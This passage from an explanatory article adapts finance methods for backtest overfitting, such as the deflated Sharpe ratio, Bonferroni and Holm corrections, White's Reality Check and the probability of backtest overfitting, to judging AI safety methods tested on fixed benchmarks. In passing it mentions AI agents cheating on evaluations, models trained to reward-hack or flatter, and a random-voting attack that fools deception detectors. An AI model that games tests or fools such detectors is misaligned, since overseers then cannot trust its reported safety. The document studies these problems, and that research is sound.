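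### Testing the winner itself

Even the revised formula tests only whether all the attempts could be useless. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that at least one variant probably works. The winner is the obvious candidate, but it could be another variant. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2019) applies a method that tests the winner directly and accounts for its having been selected because it beat the others.

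For independent variants with equal standard errors, the calculation needs only the winner and the runner-up. If the winner had no true effect, the relevant p-value is

P(a useless variant scores at least as high as the winner) / P(a useless variant scores at least as high as the runner-up)

The 7-point winner has a p-value of about 0.24 if the runner-up gained 6 points, but about 0.02 if the runner-up gained only 4. A clear lead is therefore much better evidence for the winner than a narrow one. But two variants that work equally well will have similar scores, so both may look unconvincing even when they are far better than the baseline.

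### When nobody knows the number of attempts

Many developers cannot reconstruct how many variants they tried. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, the working-paper version of the revision by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, also introduces methods based on the false discovery rate, the share of accepted strategies that have no skill. The analyst estimates what share of the strategies people try are genuine and how well a genuine one performs, then sets a pass mark high enough to keep the false discovery rate below a chosen limit. The number of attempts does not enter the formula, for the same reason it did not affect the averages for a developer who stops at the first variant to clear a fixed pass mark.

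In the safety example, suppose that 10% of variants work, that a working variant has a true gain of 5 points, and that the developer will accept a false discovery rate of 5%. The pass mark is then about 6.8 points, and the 7-point gain passes. If only 5% of variants work, the pass mark rises to 7.6 points and the same gain fails. The developer no longer needs to know the number of attempts but must instead estimate the share of variants that work, which may be just as hard for a new kind of safety method.

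## Counting the attempts

Any correction that uses N, the number of attempts, requires someone to have counted them, and in finance usually nobody has. López de Prado told Benefits Canada that a journal receiving a paper doesn't know how many experiments the researcher ran. Harvey (2017), in *The Scientific Outlook in Financial Economics*, points to the incentive behind this, since competition for space in the top journals rewards significant results. Statisticians' ethical guidelines, quoted in CIO's *The Backtesting Crisis*, call it highly misleading to pick one significant result from many tests without disclosing the rest.

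An incomplete count can change the conclusion. Suppose the developer in the running example tested 100 independent variants but has records of only 10. Using 10 as the count lowers the gain expected from luck from 5.7 points to 3.5 and raises the deflated probability of the 7-point gain from 0.73 to 0.94.

### What the records leave out

Failed attempts are the easiest to leave out of the count. A training run that a developer stops because of a poor interim score is an attempt, since a good score would have kept it going, but a run that crashed before anyone scored it is not. Informal checks are also easy to miss, such as trying a variant on 30 of the items before deciding whether to score it properly. A folder of saved models doesn't show how many graders the developer tried on them.

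Missing failures distort the deflated Sharpe ratio in two ways, because it takes both N and the spread of results from the record. If only the better half of 100 useless variants is recorded, the spread shrinks by about 40% and the hurdle falls from 5.7 points to 3.1. Calculating the noise from the number of test items instead avoids the error in the spread and gives a hurdle of 5.1 points.

Other teams' attempts on a public benchmark are harder to count, and whether they belong in N depends on how the reader heard about the result. If 20 teams each test 50 independent variants, N is 50 for a team that would have published its best result whatever happened, but 1,000 for a reader who hears only about the most successful team, which raises the hurdle to 7.3 points.

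Teams also inherit ideas from papers that became popular by doing well on the same benchmark, so even a team's first attempt may benefit from luck in an earlier search. CXO Advisory summarises an argument that these inherited trials make it impractical to correct Sharpe ratios by counting individual trials. The proposed alternative is to assume that backtesting has been nearly exhaustive and count groups of similar trials. An unrecorded trial would then usually fall into a group already counted. Near-exhaustive testing is a much less plausible assumption for a new kind of safety method, which few people have tried.

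### The effective number of attempts

Similar variants tend to be lucky together. If the 400 items suit one variant, they will probably suit a copy trained at a slightly different learning rate, so testing the copy adds little to the chance of a high score. The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would produce the same selection inflation as the correlated attempts. If the developer's 100 variants amount to 10 independent attempts, the hurdle is 3.5 points and the deflated probability is 0.94.

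When the noise in every pair of measured gains has the same correlation ρ, the conversion is simple:

expected best gain from luck = √(1 − ρ) × expected best gain if independent

The shared part of the noise raises or lowers all the variants together, so it cannot help one beat the others. With a correlation of 0.5, the hurdle for 100 variants falls from 5.7 points to 4.0, about the same as for 16 independent attempts. Gains are often somewhat correlated just because the developer measures them all from the same baseline. If the unmodified model scored low by chance on these items, all 100 gains look too large.

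This effective number matches the average inflation, but it understates the risk of an exceptionally lucky search. The best of 100 useless variants correlated at 0.5 would gain 7 points or more in about 4% of searches, compared with only 1.4% for the best of 16 independent ones.

### Grouping strategies by their returns

López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, give two reasons why N is usually unknown. Researchers hide their trials or fail to track them, and even those who record every trial find that the trials are related. Their answer to the second problem is to sort the recorded strategies into clusters and count the clusters:

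1. Calculate the correlation between the returns of each pair of strategies, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − correlation)/2). Identical returns have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite returns a distance of 1.
2. Compare each strategy's full list of distances with every other strategy's list. Two strategies count as close if they stand in the same relation to the whole collection.
3. Sort the strategies into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each one to the nearest of k centres. Try every k from 2 to N − 1, with several random starting points.
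4. Give each strategy a silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from its own cluster and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. Keep the grouping with the highest average score relative to the standard deviation of the scores.
5. If more than two clusters are of below-average quality, regroup their members and keep the new grouping if it is better.

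López de Prado and Lewis then combine each cluster into a single portfolio and calculate its Sharpe ratio. The number of clusters replaces N in the deflated Sharpe ratio, and the variance of the clusters' ratios replaces the variance across all strategies. Near-copies end up in one cluster, so researchers can't game the deflated Sharpe ratio by padding the record with them.

They tested the procedure on simulated sets of 20 to 160 strategies, each containing a known number of groups. It often recovered the right number, with some outliers. But the simulated groups were always distinct and had at least two members each. In a real search, variants may differ so gradually that there is no right number of groups. The procedure also never tries as many clusters as there are strategies, so it cannot correctly count a set of strategies that are all independent.

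Counting clusters also ignores selection within each one. Suppose the 100 variants form ten unrelated clusters of ten, and the gains within a cluster have a correlation of 0.7. The developer still picks the best of all 100 variants. The expected gain from luck is 5.0 points, the same as from about 47 independent attempts, not ten.

### Grouping safety methods by their item results

For safety methods, the developer can record each variant's gain over the baseline on each item (+1, −1 or 0) in a table with one row per variant and one column per item. The correlation between two rows measures how similarly the chance selection of items affects the two variants' measured gains. Suppose two variants each differ from the baseline on 80 of 400 items. If 60 of those changes are the same for both and the rest fall on different items, the correlation is about 0.75.

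Developers should use gains here instead of simple agreement, because agreement is high whenever scores are high. Two unrelated models that each pass 95% of items will agree on about 90% of them.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the similarity between models when estimating how many can be reliably tested on the same data. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made their mistakes independently. If this similarity is ignored, 50,000 test images are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the scores of about 257,000 models chosen in advance are all within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises the number of models about fourfold.

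They found the same pattern within single searches. An automated search for image-model designs produced models that were about 97% accurate and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their mistakes were independent. This similarity helps explain why heavily used benchmarks stayed so reliable. Mania and colleagues leave open whether it extends beyond image classification, and it can't be assumed for safety methods as different as new training data and a rewritten system prompt. When developers learn from earlier scores, the argument also requires that all the models they might have built be similar, which is much harder to check than whether the models they did build are similar.

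### Choosing the grouping that gives the wanted answer

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, calculates the effective number of attempts another way, by dividing the square of the actual number by the sum of the squared entries in the attempts' correlation matrix. The result equals the actual number if the attempts are independent and 1 if they are identical. Nikolopoulos uses it to describe how inflation grows in certain structured searches and does not claim that it works for every pattern of correlation.

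For the ten groups of ten variants, different methods give very different answers.

| How the developer counts the 100 variants | N | Hurdle, in points | Deflated probability of the 7-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant | 100 | 5.7 | 0.73 |
| Matching the average inflation | 47 | 5.0 | 0.82 |
| Nikolopoulos's formula | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0.90 |
| Ten clusters | 10 | 3.5 | 0.94 |
| Eight clusters | 8 | 3.3 | 0.95 |

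A developer who wants to reach 0.95 only has to merge ten clusters into eight, and could easily find a reason to. Changing the distance measure might be enough, as might rerunning k-means from new random starting points until it produces fewer clusters. The basic clustering function in López de Prado and Lewis's published code is limited to ten clusters by default. Their full procedure overrides that limit, but someone who used the basic function alone on 100 independent variants would get a count of ten or fewer.

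The developer can prevent this by fixing the grouping method before seeing any scores and by also reporting the result for the raw count. If the attempts are positively correlated, the raw count gives the strictest test, so a gain that passes with N = 100 needs no clustering. When the two results differ, the most defensible hurdle is one that matches the average inflation, because that is what the hurdle is meant to measure. The developer can estimate this inflation by simulating useless variants with the observed correlations.

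### What a usable log holds

To support these calculations, a log needs an entry for every scored version, including checkpoints, repeat scorings and partial runs. Each entry should identify the grader, prompt and items used, and record the result on each item, since an average score cannot show whether two variants passed the same items. For 1,000 attempts on 400 pass-or-fail items, these results take up only about 50 kilobytes.

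Each entry should also name its parent, the version that the developer changed to produce it. Readers can then tell which variants came from a list written in advance and which the developer based on earlier scores. This distinction matters because no value of N fully corrects for adaptive reuse. The entry should also record why the run stopped, so that readers can distinguish hardware failures from runs abandoned because of a bad score.

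López de Prado has published an example from finance. AQR's *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) reports the tests behind a real strategy and uses them to estimate its deflated Sharpe ratio. It argues that the key is to disclose the intermediate results the researcher discarded. A safety paper could do this with a table of each cluster's size, best gain and average gain, published alongside the full item results.

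AI agents make complete logs much easier to keep. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues on compressing research strategies, the agents had no validation items in their workspace and could get a score only through a single evaluation program. Such a program can log every request without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. The log is complete only if the agents have no other copy of the items, which is hard to ensure for a public benchmark.

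Agents also make far more attempts, such as the 1,601 that Chen and colleagues checked for cheating. With 1,000 independent variants, the hurdle would exceed the 7-point gain. Agents that run on the same model and share a leaderboard may produce such similar methods that the effective number of independent variants is far lower, but only the item-level results can establish that.

### When N is unknown

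Setting a pass mark by the false discovery rate does not require knowing N, but the analyst needs to know how many strategies have no skill. Researchers disagree about whether published results can show this. Chen (2024), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, calculates bounds from the summary statistics of earlier papers, and most of these bounds imply that at least 75% of the findings are true. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, prove that when reported backtests come from a search, their statistics alone are not enough to identify the share of false findings. Safety research has far fewer comparable results.

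A more practical option is to report the break-even N, the largest number of independent attempts at which the result would still be convincing. If p is the chance that one useless variant would do as well as the winner, the break-even N for a 0.95 standard is the largest N for which

(1 − p)^N ≥ 0.95

This is roughly 0.05/p. With the running example's 400 items and 20% disagreement rate, it rises steeply with the measured gain.

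| Measured gain | Break-even N |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 |
| 6 points | 14 |
| 7 points | 58 |
| 8 points | about 300 |
| 9 points | about 1,800 |

The original deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter, with a break-even N of only 8 for the 7-point gain.

Readers can then compare the break-even N with what they know about the search. A developer with no log may still know how much computing time the project used. If each training run took half an hour and the project had one chip for 20 hours, it produced at most 40 trained variants. If the developer scored each variant only once, with one grader, that count is below the break-even N for a 7-point gain. With five chips the limit would be 200, and the developer would need better records or a gain of about 8 points.

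## Stricter thresholds and bootstrap tests for the best attempt

The break-even N is useful when nobody knows how many attempts a developer made. A bootstrap test is better if the developer kept item-level results for every attempt, because it takes the correlations between attempts from those results and needs no value of N. If only p-values are available, the developer can apply a simpler rule that sets a stricter threshold for each attempt. The right rule depends on which mistake the developer most wants to avoid.

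### Any false discovery, or too many

A discovery is an attempt that a test declares better than the baseline. It is false if the attempt's true effect is zero or negative. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, describe two error rates that a developer might limit. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false, counted as zero if there are no discoveries.

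Harvey and Liu think the familywise error rate suits a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe, while asset managers may accept some false discoveries. A developer about to put one method into a deployed model is closer to the space mission, while someone choosing methods to retest on new items can accept a few mistakes. If every attempt is useless, the familywise error rate equals the false discovery rate, because any discovery makes the false share 100%.

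Three common rules work from the p-values of M attempts, sorted from smallest to largest, and an error limit α, usually 5%:

- **Bonferroni** accepts every attempt with a p-value of at most α/M.
- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with α/M, the next with α/(M − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/M, and accepts the k attempts with the smallest p-values.

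Bonferroni and Holm limit the familywise error rate, and Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate. Harvey and Liu compare such rules on six p-values. The p-value thresholds for α = 5% are as follows.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
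| 0.0135 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.0450 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.0600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the six p-values would pass an uncorrected 5% test. One passes under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Under Holm, 0.0135 fails even though it is below its own limit, because the procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit, which is 0.0128.

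Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent. Harvey and Liu prefer a version by Benjamini and Yekutieli that holds under any dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, which is 2.45 for six tests. In this example it still accepts four, but only narrowly.

Limiting the false discovery rate gives weak protection to someone who cares about one particular attempt. Suppose that 50 of a developer's 100 variants are versions of a method that obviously works, and the other 50 are independent and useless. The 50 good variants take the first 50 places in the ranking, so the best useless one needs a p-value of at most 51 × 0.05/100 = 0.0255, instead of the 0.0005 required for first place. At least one useless variant will pass in more than 70% of searches. The false discovery rate stays below 5% because far more good variants pass than useless ones, but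 this doesn't help a developer who deploys a useless one.

### Twenty-eight reported comparisons

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Africa and Mani studied seven methods that train a model to give similar outputs for related inputs. They applied each method to models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways, including sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each of the 28 combinations, they tested whether the share of runs in which the bad behaviour decreased differed from half.

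The paper used a Bonferroni correction for its 28 tests, which sets the threshold at 0.05/28 = 0.00179. Thirteen of the p-values are below 0.05, and six remain significant after the correction. Holm would accept the same six results, while Benjamini–Hochberg would accept twelve. Benjamini–Yekutieli would accept only six, so half of the twelve depend on Benjamini–Hochberg's assumption about how the tests are related. One method reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but made sycophancy worse in 18 of them.

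Correcting for 28 comparisons was good practice, but it cannot cover comparisons that a paper leaves out. Africa and Mani say they dropped a fifth kind of misbehaviour because they couldn't produce it reliably, and they ran further experiments whose tests fall outside the 28. They also say they counted improved runs, instead of relying on average effects, because the effects varied so much. That suggests they had seen some results before choosing the measure.

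Dividing 0.05 by a result's p-value gives the maximum number of comparisons at which the result would stay significant under a Bonferroni correction. The weakest of the six results has a p-value of 0.0004, so it would stay significant with up to about 124 comparisons. The strongest would stay significant with up to about 26,000. A few unreported analyses would therefore not overturn the main findings.

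A more serious concern is that the test treats every run as independent, although most of the runs repeat the same few models with five random seeds each. If a model's five runs tend to give similar results, the p-values are too small even before any correction.

### A t-statistic of 3

When nobody can reconstruct the full search behind a result, one proposal from finance is to raise the standard for everyone. It comes from research on factors, characteristics such as a company's size that supposedly explain why some stocks earn more than others. Researchers usually judge a factor by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which corresponds to z in the safety example. The customary threshold is about 2. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) argue that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0 because researchers have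 already tested hundreds of others, at least 316 of which they catalogue. They conclude that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, but other researchers dispute this.

In the running example, with 400 items and a standard error of 2.24 points, a threshold of 2 standard errors corresponds to a gain of 4.5 points and a threshold of 3 to a gain of 6.7 points. If 100 independent variants are all useless, at least one will pass the lower threshold in about 90% of searches and the higher one in about 13%. A threshold of 3 is therefore much better but still too low for a search of this size, because it keeps the chance of a false discovery below 5% only if there are at most 37 independent variants.

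*Backtesting and Validation*, a chapter from a finance course, gives a Bonferroni threshold of about 3.5 for 100 two-sided tests, which count large losses as well as large gains as evidence of an effect. Harvey and Liu also use two-sided tests, because an investor can profit from a reliably losing strategy by taking the opposite positions. A safety developer has no such use for a variant that makes the model more deceptive, so a one-sided test, with a threshold of about 3.3, makes more sense.

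A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but somebody has to choose it. Harvey and colleagues based theirs on decades of published factors, and they give historical cutoffs from the first tests in 1967 onward. Safety research has no comparable catalogue. If the field adopted a threshold of 3 from finance, that number would reflect how many factors economists had tested, not how many jailbreak defences a safety team had tried.

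### The haircut

Investors often halve the Sharpe ratio of a backtest to allow for data mining. Harvey and Liu call this discount a haircut and propose calculating it:

1. Convert the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic by multiplying it by the square root of the number of returns, and find its p-value.
2. Adjust the p-value for the number of tests.
3. Find the smaller t-statistic that would give the adjusted p-value in a single test.
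4. Convert that t-statistic back to a Sharpe ratio.

In their example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns. Its p-value is 0.0008 for a single test and 0.15 after adjusting for 200 independent tests. In a single test, a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would give a p-value of 0.15, so the adjustment cuts the ratio by about 60%.

The same steps work for a safety score. The 7-point gain has a two-sided p-value of 0.0017. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 100 to get 0.17, which corresponds to a z of 1.36, or a gain of about 3 points. A one-sided calculation gives the same answer because it halves the p-value both before and after the correction. With the same standard error and 100 variants, the haircuts for other gains are as follows.

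| Measured gain | Gain after the haircut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.8 | 87% |
| 7 points | 3.0 | 57% |
| 8 points | 4.7 | 41% |
| 9 points | 6.2 | 31% |
| 10 points | 7.5 | 25% |

The haircut is largest for marginal results, which is Harvey and Liu's main objection to halving every result. A flat 50% haircut would be too lenient for the 6-point gain and too harsh for the 10-point one.

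The 3-point figure left after the haircut measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the true gain. The best of 100 variants with a 7-point gain is about as convincing as a single planned test with a 3-point gain, which is not very convincing. The earlier shrinkage calculation did estimate the true gain, and its similar result of 3.1 points is a coincidence. If true gains had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 2, the shrinkage estimate would rise to 5.8 points, but the haircut would still give 3.

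Harvey and Liu admit that the method requires judgement about the number of tests, the significance level and the type of correction. The Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli corrections also require the p-values of the other strategies people have tried, which Harvey and Liu estimate from a model of more than 300 published factors. A safety developer with a complete log can use the p-values of the actual attempts instead.

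### White's Reality Check

Every calculation so far either ignores the correlation between attempts or compresses it into a single number. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, avoids this by simulating the luck in the whole search at once. His null hypothesis is that the best model is no better than a benchmark, which in safety research would be the unmodified model. With the running example's 100 variants and 400 items, the test works like this:

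1. Make a table with one row per attempt and one column per item, and enter each attempt's gain over the baseline (+1, −1 or 0). Average each row and note the largest average, which is 7 points.
2. Draw 400 items at random from the 400 columns, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for every row.
3. Calculate each attempt's average gain on the redrawn items and subtract its original average. This is called recentring.
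4. Record the largest recentred gain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest recentred gain is 7 points or more.

Recentring subtracts the original average gain from the redrawn gains, which leaves only the variation due to which items happened to be in the test. The simulation then represents a search in which no attempt brings a real improvement. Without recentring, the winner's redrawn gains would scatter around 7 points, so the observed 7 would always look ordinary.

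If several items share a passage or a scenario template, the developer should redraw whole groups of related items in step 2, because redrawing them one by one would make the gains look more precise than they are. White similarly redraws prices in runs of consecutive days, since neighbouring days may be related.

He demonstrated the test on daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index. He built 3,654 forecasting models, one for every possible set of three from 29 indicators of the kind traders use. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of 758 trading days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested as if it were the only model, but 0.204 under the Reality Check.

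A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654, giving the maximum p-value of 1. The Reality Check is far less severe because the models share indicators and make similar forecasts. Its p-value of 0.204 is what about 63 independent models would give. When White judged the same 3,654 models by squared forecasting error, the p-value rose from 0.107 to 0.367, equivalent to only about four independent models. No single effective number of attempts would have been right for both measures.

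### Why every attempt needs the same redrawn items

Using the same draw for all the rows preserves the correlations between them. If two variants fix the same 60 failures, a draw that contains many of those items raises both gains, so the second variant barely increases the chance of a high maximum. An exact copy of a variant doesn't change the maximum. Adding 900 copies of the unmodified model lowered the hurdle in the deflated Sharpe ratio, but it would have practically no effect here.

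Drawing separate items for each row would destroy this information and treat the variants as independent, which makes the test too strict when they are strongly related. Bonferroni and Holm have the same problem because both in effect assume the worst possible pattern of dependence, as Romano and Wolf (2005) explain in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*. The table shows how much correlation changes the result for 100 useless variants, assuming normal noise and the same correlation between every pair.

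| Correlation between variants | Gain needed to pass at 5% | p-value of the 7-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 points | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 points | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 5.9 points | 0.014 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for variants of one recipe. If each variant differs from the baseline on 80 items, any two would share about 64 of those changes. The 7-point gain then passes the bootstrap test easily, while the one-sided Bonferroni p-value remains 0.09.

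The threshold falls less than the effective number of attempts would imply. With a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is about five, and the threshold for five independent variants would be a gain of only 5.2 points. Unlike the effective number, the Reality Check accounts for luck that raises all the variants' scores at once.

### Including other people's attempts

One team can also continue a test that another began. White points out that a researcher who adds a new model needs only the best result so far and, for each bootstrap repetition, the largest recentred gain so far, provided that everyone uses the same data, benchmark and random draws. The researcher then updates any of these figures that the new model exceeds.

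A leaderboard's host could therefore store a list of 1,000 running maxima and update it with every submission, without publishing anyone's method. The p-value of the leading result would gradually rise as other teams tried and failed to beat it. This works only if teams submit their failures as well as their successes.

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a search that nobody recorded. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White expanded the 26 trading rules from an earlier study to represent the full range from which they came, then applied the Reality Check to a century of daily prices. A safety developer could reconstruct a search over learning rates and numbers of training passes by running every combination. A search over ideas would be much harder to reconstruct because there is no natural list of ideas to test.

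### Hopeless variants and noisy ones

A developer could accidentally weaken the Reality Check by testing many bad variants. The test recentres every attempt as if its true gain were zero, so even an attempt that clearly made the model worse adds noise to the simulated maximum, though it had no real chance of being the best. If the developer tests 1,000 independent variants and 900 of them clearly make the model worse, the threshold is 8.7 points and the p-value of the 7-point gain is 0.58. Without those 900 variants, the threshold would be 7.3 points and the p-value 0.08.

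As Romano and Wolf describe it, Hansen's test for superior predictive ability reduces the influence of attempts that do significantly worse than the benchmark, so in this example the result would be close to the one for 100 variants. The test also adds a step, dividing each attempt's gain by its standard error before taking the largest.

That division matters when some variants change the model much more than others. A variant that differs from the baseline on 60% of items has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 points for one that differs on 8%. If the search includes both kinds, the variants with larger standard errors will usually produce the largest simulated gains. Those gains would set a high threshold even for a low-variance variant whose 7-point gain is five standard errors above zero. Comparing standardised gains measures each variant's gain relative to its own standard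 error.

### Which attempts beat the baseline?

White's and Hansen's tests answer only whether the best attempt beats the baseline. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method also looks for others that do:

1. Run the simulation with all the attempts and find the value that the largest recentred gain exceeds in only 5% of repetitions. Accept every attempt whose measured gain is above this value.
2. Remove the accepted attempts and find the new value for those that remain, which is usually lower. Accept any attempts that exceed it.
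3. Continue until a round accepts nothing.

The stepwise method keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% in large samples, regardless of which attempts work. Romano and Wolf note that White proved this for his test only in the case where no attempt works. The difference matters to a developer who wants to deploy the winning variant, because the stepwise method supports a claim about that variant instead of showing only that something in the search worked.

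The later rounds may not lower the threshold much. If half of 100 independent variants passed the first round at 7.3 points, the threshold for the other half would still be 6.9. It falls further when the variants that passed contributed most of the noise.

Identifying the best attempt is harder than finding those that beat the baseline. The model confidence set is meant to keep every model that cannot be distinguished from the best on the available data. Aparicio and López de Prado tested it on simulated trading strategies in *How hard is it to pick the right model?* and found that it needed a very high signal-to-noise ratio to be usable. With 200 or 400 test items and several variants within a few points of each other, a safety developer should expect a group of good candidates rather than a single winner.

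### Limits of the tests

The bootstrap tests need the result of every attempt on every item. Many teams save only average scores, so they have to use Bonferroni or guess the correlations between attempts. Partial runs are also a problem, because an attempt scored on only 30 items leaves most of its row in the table blank. Even a good simulation doesn't account for the extra chances of a lucky high score from attempts missing from the table.

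Strict thresholds also reject real improvements. Suppose one of 100 independent variants has a true gain of 5 points. In a single planned test, it would pass a one-sided 5% threshold about 72% of the time. When all 100 are tested, the threshold rises to 7.3 points, and the variant would pass about 15% of the time. If the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.8, it would pass 35% of the time. If the variants were independent but the test had 1,600 items instead of 400, it would pass 88% of the time.

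The usual 5% limit doesn't account for the harm of discarding a method that would have made a model more honest. Harvey and Liu (2020) propose choosing the threshold according to how many missed discoveries one would accept to avoid a false one. They find that existing methods lack the power to identify fund managers who really outperform. A developer who can easily retest on new items could reasonably use a lenient threshold to choose candidates and save the strict one for the retest.

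More data and better records do not help if the developer designed later attempts from earlier scores on the same items. The bootstrap redraws the items but keeps the list of attempts fixed, even though different items would have led the developer to make different attempts. In the random-voting attack on the deception detectors, for example, the final vote beats guessing by 16 points, which is more than six standard errors. The Reality Check would almost certainly misclassify that lead as a real improvement, even if the attacker recorded all 200 random lists as well as the final vote.

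## The probability of backtest overfitting: does the winner stay good on other data?

The deflated Sharpe ratio and the Reality Check both test whether luck could explain the best attempt's score. A developer who has to pick one method may care more about whether picking the top scorer is reliable, meaning that the winner would still have ranked well if the test had contained different items.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the probability that the strategy with the best results on the data used for choosing will rank below the median strategy on other data. A strategy picked at random would do so half the time, so a PBO of 0.5 means that choosing by score did no better than a random pick. A PBO near 0 means that the winner rarely ranks below the median on other data.

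### Every way of halving the data

Bailey and colleagues estimate the PBO with a procedure they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per time period and one column per strategy, including the rejected strategies.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy that did best on them.
4. Rank all N strategies on the remaining blocks, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Divide the winner's rank by N + 1 to get its relative rank, ω, and calculate the logit, λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)).
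5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every way of taking half of the blocks. The PBO is the share of these splits in which λ is zero or negative, which means that the winner fell at or below the median.

Bailey and colleagues recommend sixteen blocks for most cases, which gives 16! / (8! · 8!) = 12,870 splits. One could count the ranks without calculating logits, but a plot of the logits also shows how consistent the winner's rank is from split to split.

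In a hypothetical example, a developer has scored four safety methods on 400 items and divided the items into four blocks of 100. The table shows each method's gain over the baseline, in percentage points.

| Block | Method W | Method X | Method Y | Method Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| All 400 items | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |

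There are six ways to take two of the four blocks.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Gain on those blocks | Gain on the other two | Rank there (4 is best) | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | W | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| A and C | W | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| A and D | W | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| B and C | Y | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| B and D | W | 6.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
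| C and D | Y | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

The winner fell below the median in three of the six splits, so the PBO is 0.5. Yet every winner beat the baseline on the blocks not used to choose it. The winners' average gain was 8.0 points on the blocks used to choose them and 4.7 on the others. Bailey and colleagues recommend reporting this drop and the share of splits in which the winner makes a loss (zero here) alongside the PBO.

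Each choice in the table used only 200 items, which leaves more room for luck than a choice based on all 400, so the drop is not an estimate of how much selection inflated method W's 7-point gain.

### Good ranks and bad methods

Because the PBO depends only on ranks, adding the same amount to every method's gain does not change it. The next table gives the average PBO for the running example of 100 independent variants, 400 items and a standard error of 2.24 points. The PBO from a single search can be well above or below that average. Among useless variants, for example, a PBO of 0.35 or 0.65 would not be unusual.

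| True gains of the 100 variants | Expected PBO | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 0 | 0.50 | 5.7 | 0 |
| All exactly 5 points | 0.50 | 10.7 | 5 |
| Average 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.23 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Average −5, standard deviation 2 | 0.23 | 2.6 | −1.6 |

If every variant works equally well, the PBO is as high as if none worked, because the winner beats the others only by luck. Bailey and colleagues note that a high PBO can occur in a group of strategies that all have skill. A developer can then safely deploy any variant but should not report the top score. In the last row, the PBO is fairly low because the variants really differ, but even the winner makes the model slightly worse.

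Adding variants that are bound to fail can make the PBO look even better. Suppose a developer tests 100 variants that have no effect and 100 that badly damage the model. The winner always comes from the first group, which always fills the top half of the ranking, so the PBO is 0 even though no variant improves the model. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding trials that are bound to fail. By contrast, such variants make the Reality Check too strict.

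*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) reports a case of this kind from real markets. An AI agent proposed 100 strategies for trading large US stocks and tested them on prices from 2017 to 2021. The PBO was 0.01, but the best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 in those years to 0.18 in 2022–2025. Gencay argues that because most of the candidates lost money, the winner could keep its rank while losing nearly all of its profit. But the PBO calculation used only the 2017–2021 prices, so luck or market conditions that lasted throughout those years could also explain the result.

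In another of Gencay's searches, on a mixed set of 39 funds, the PBO was 0.80, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on later prices. The high PBO was a correct warning, available before anyone looked at those prices. Two searches are too few to show how often the PBO gives a correct warning.

### Tests on simulated strategies

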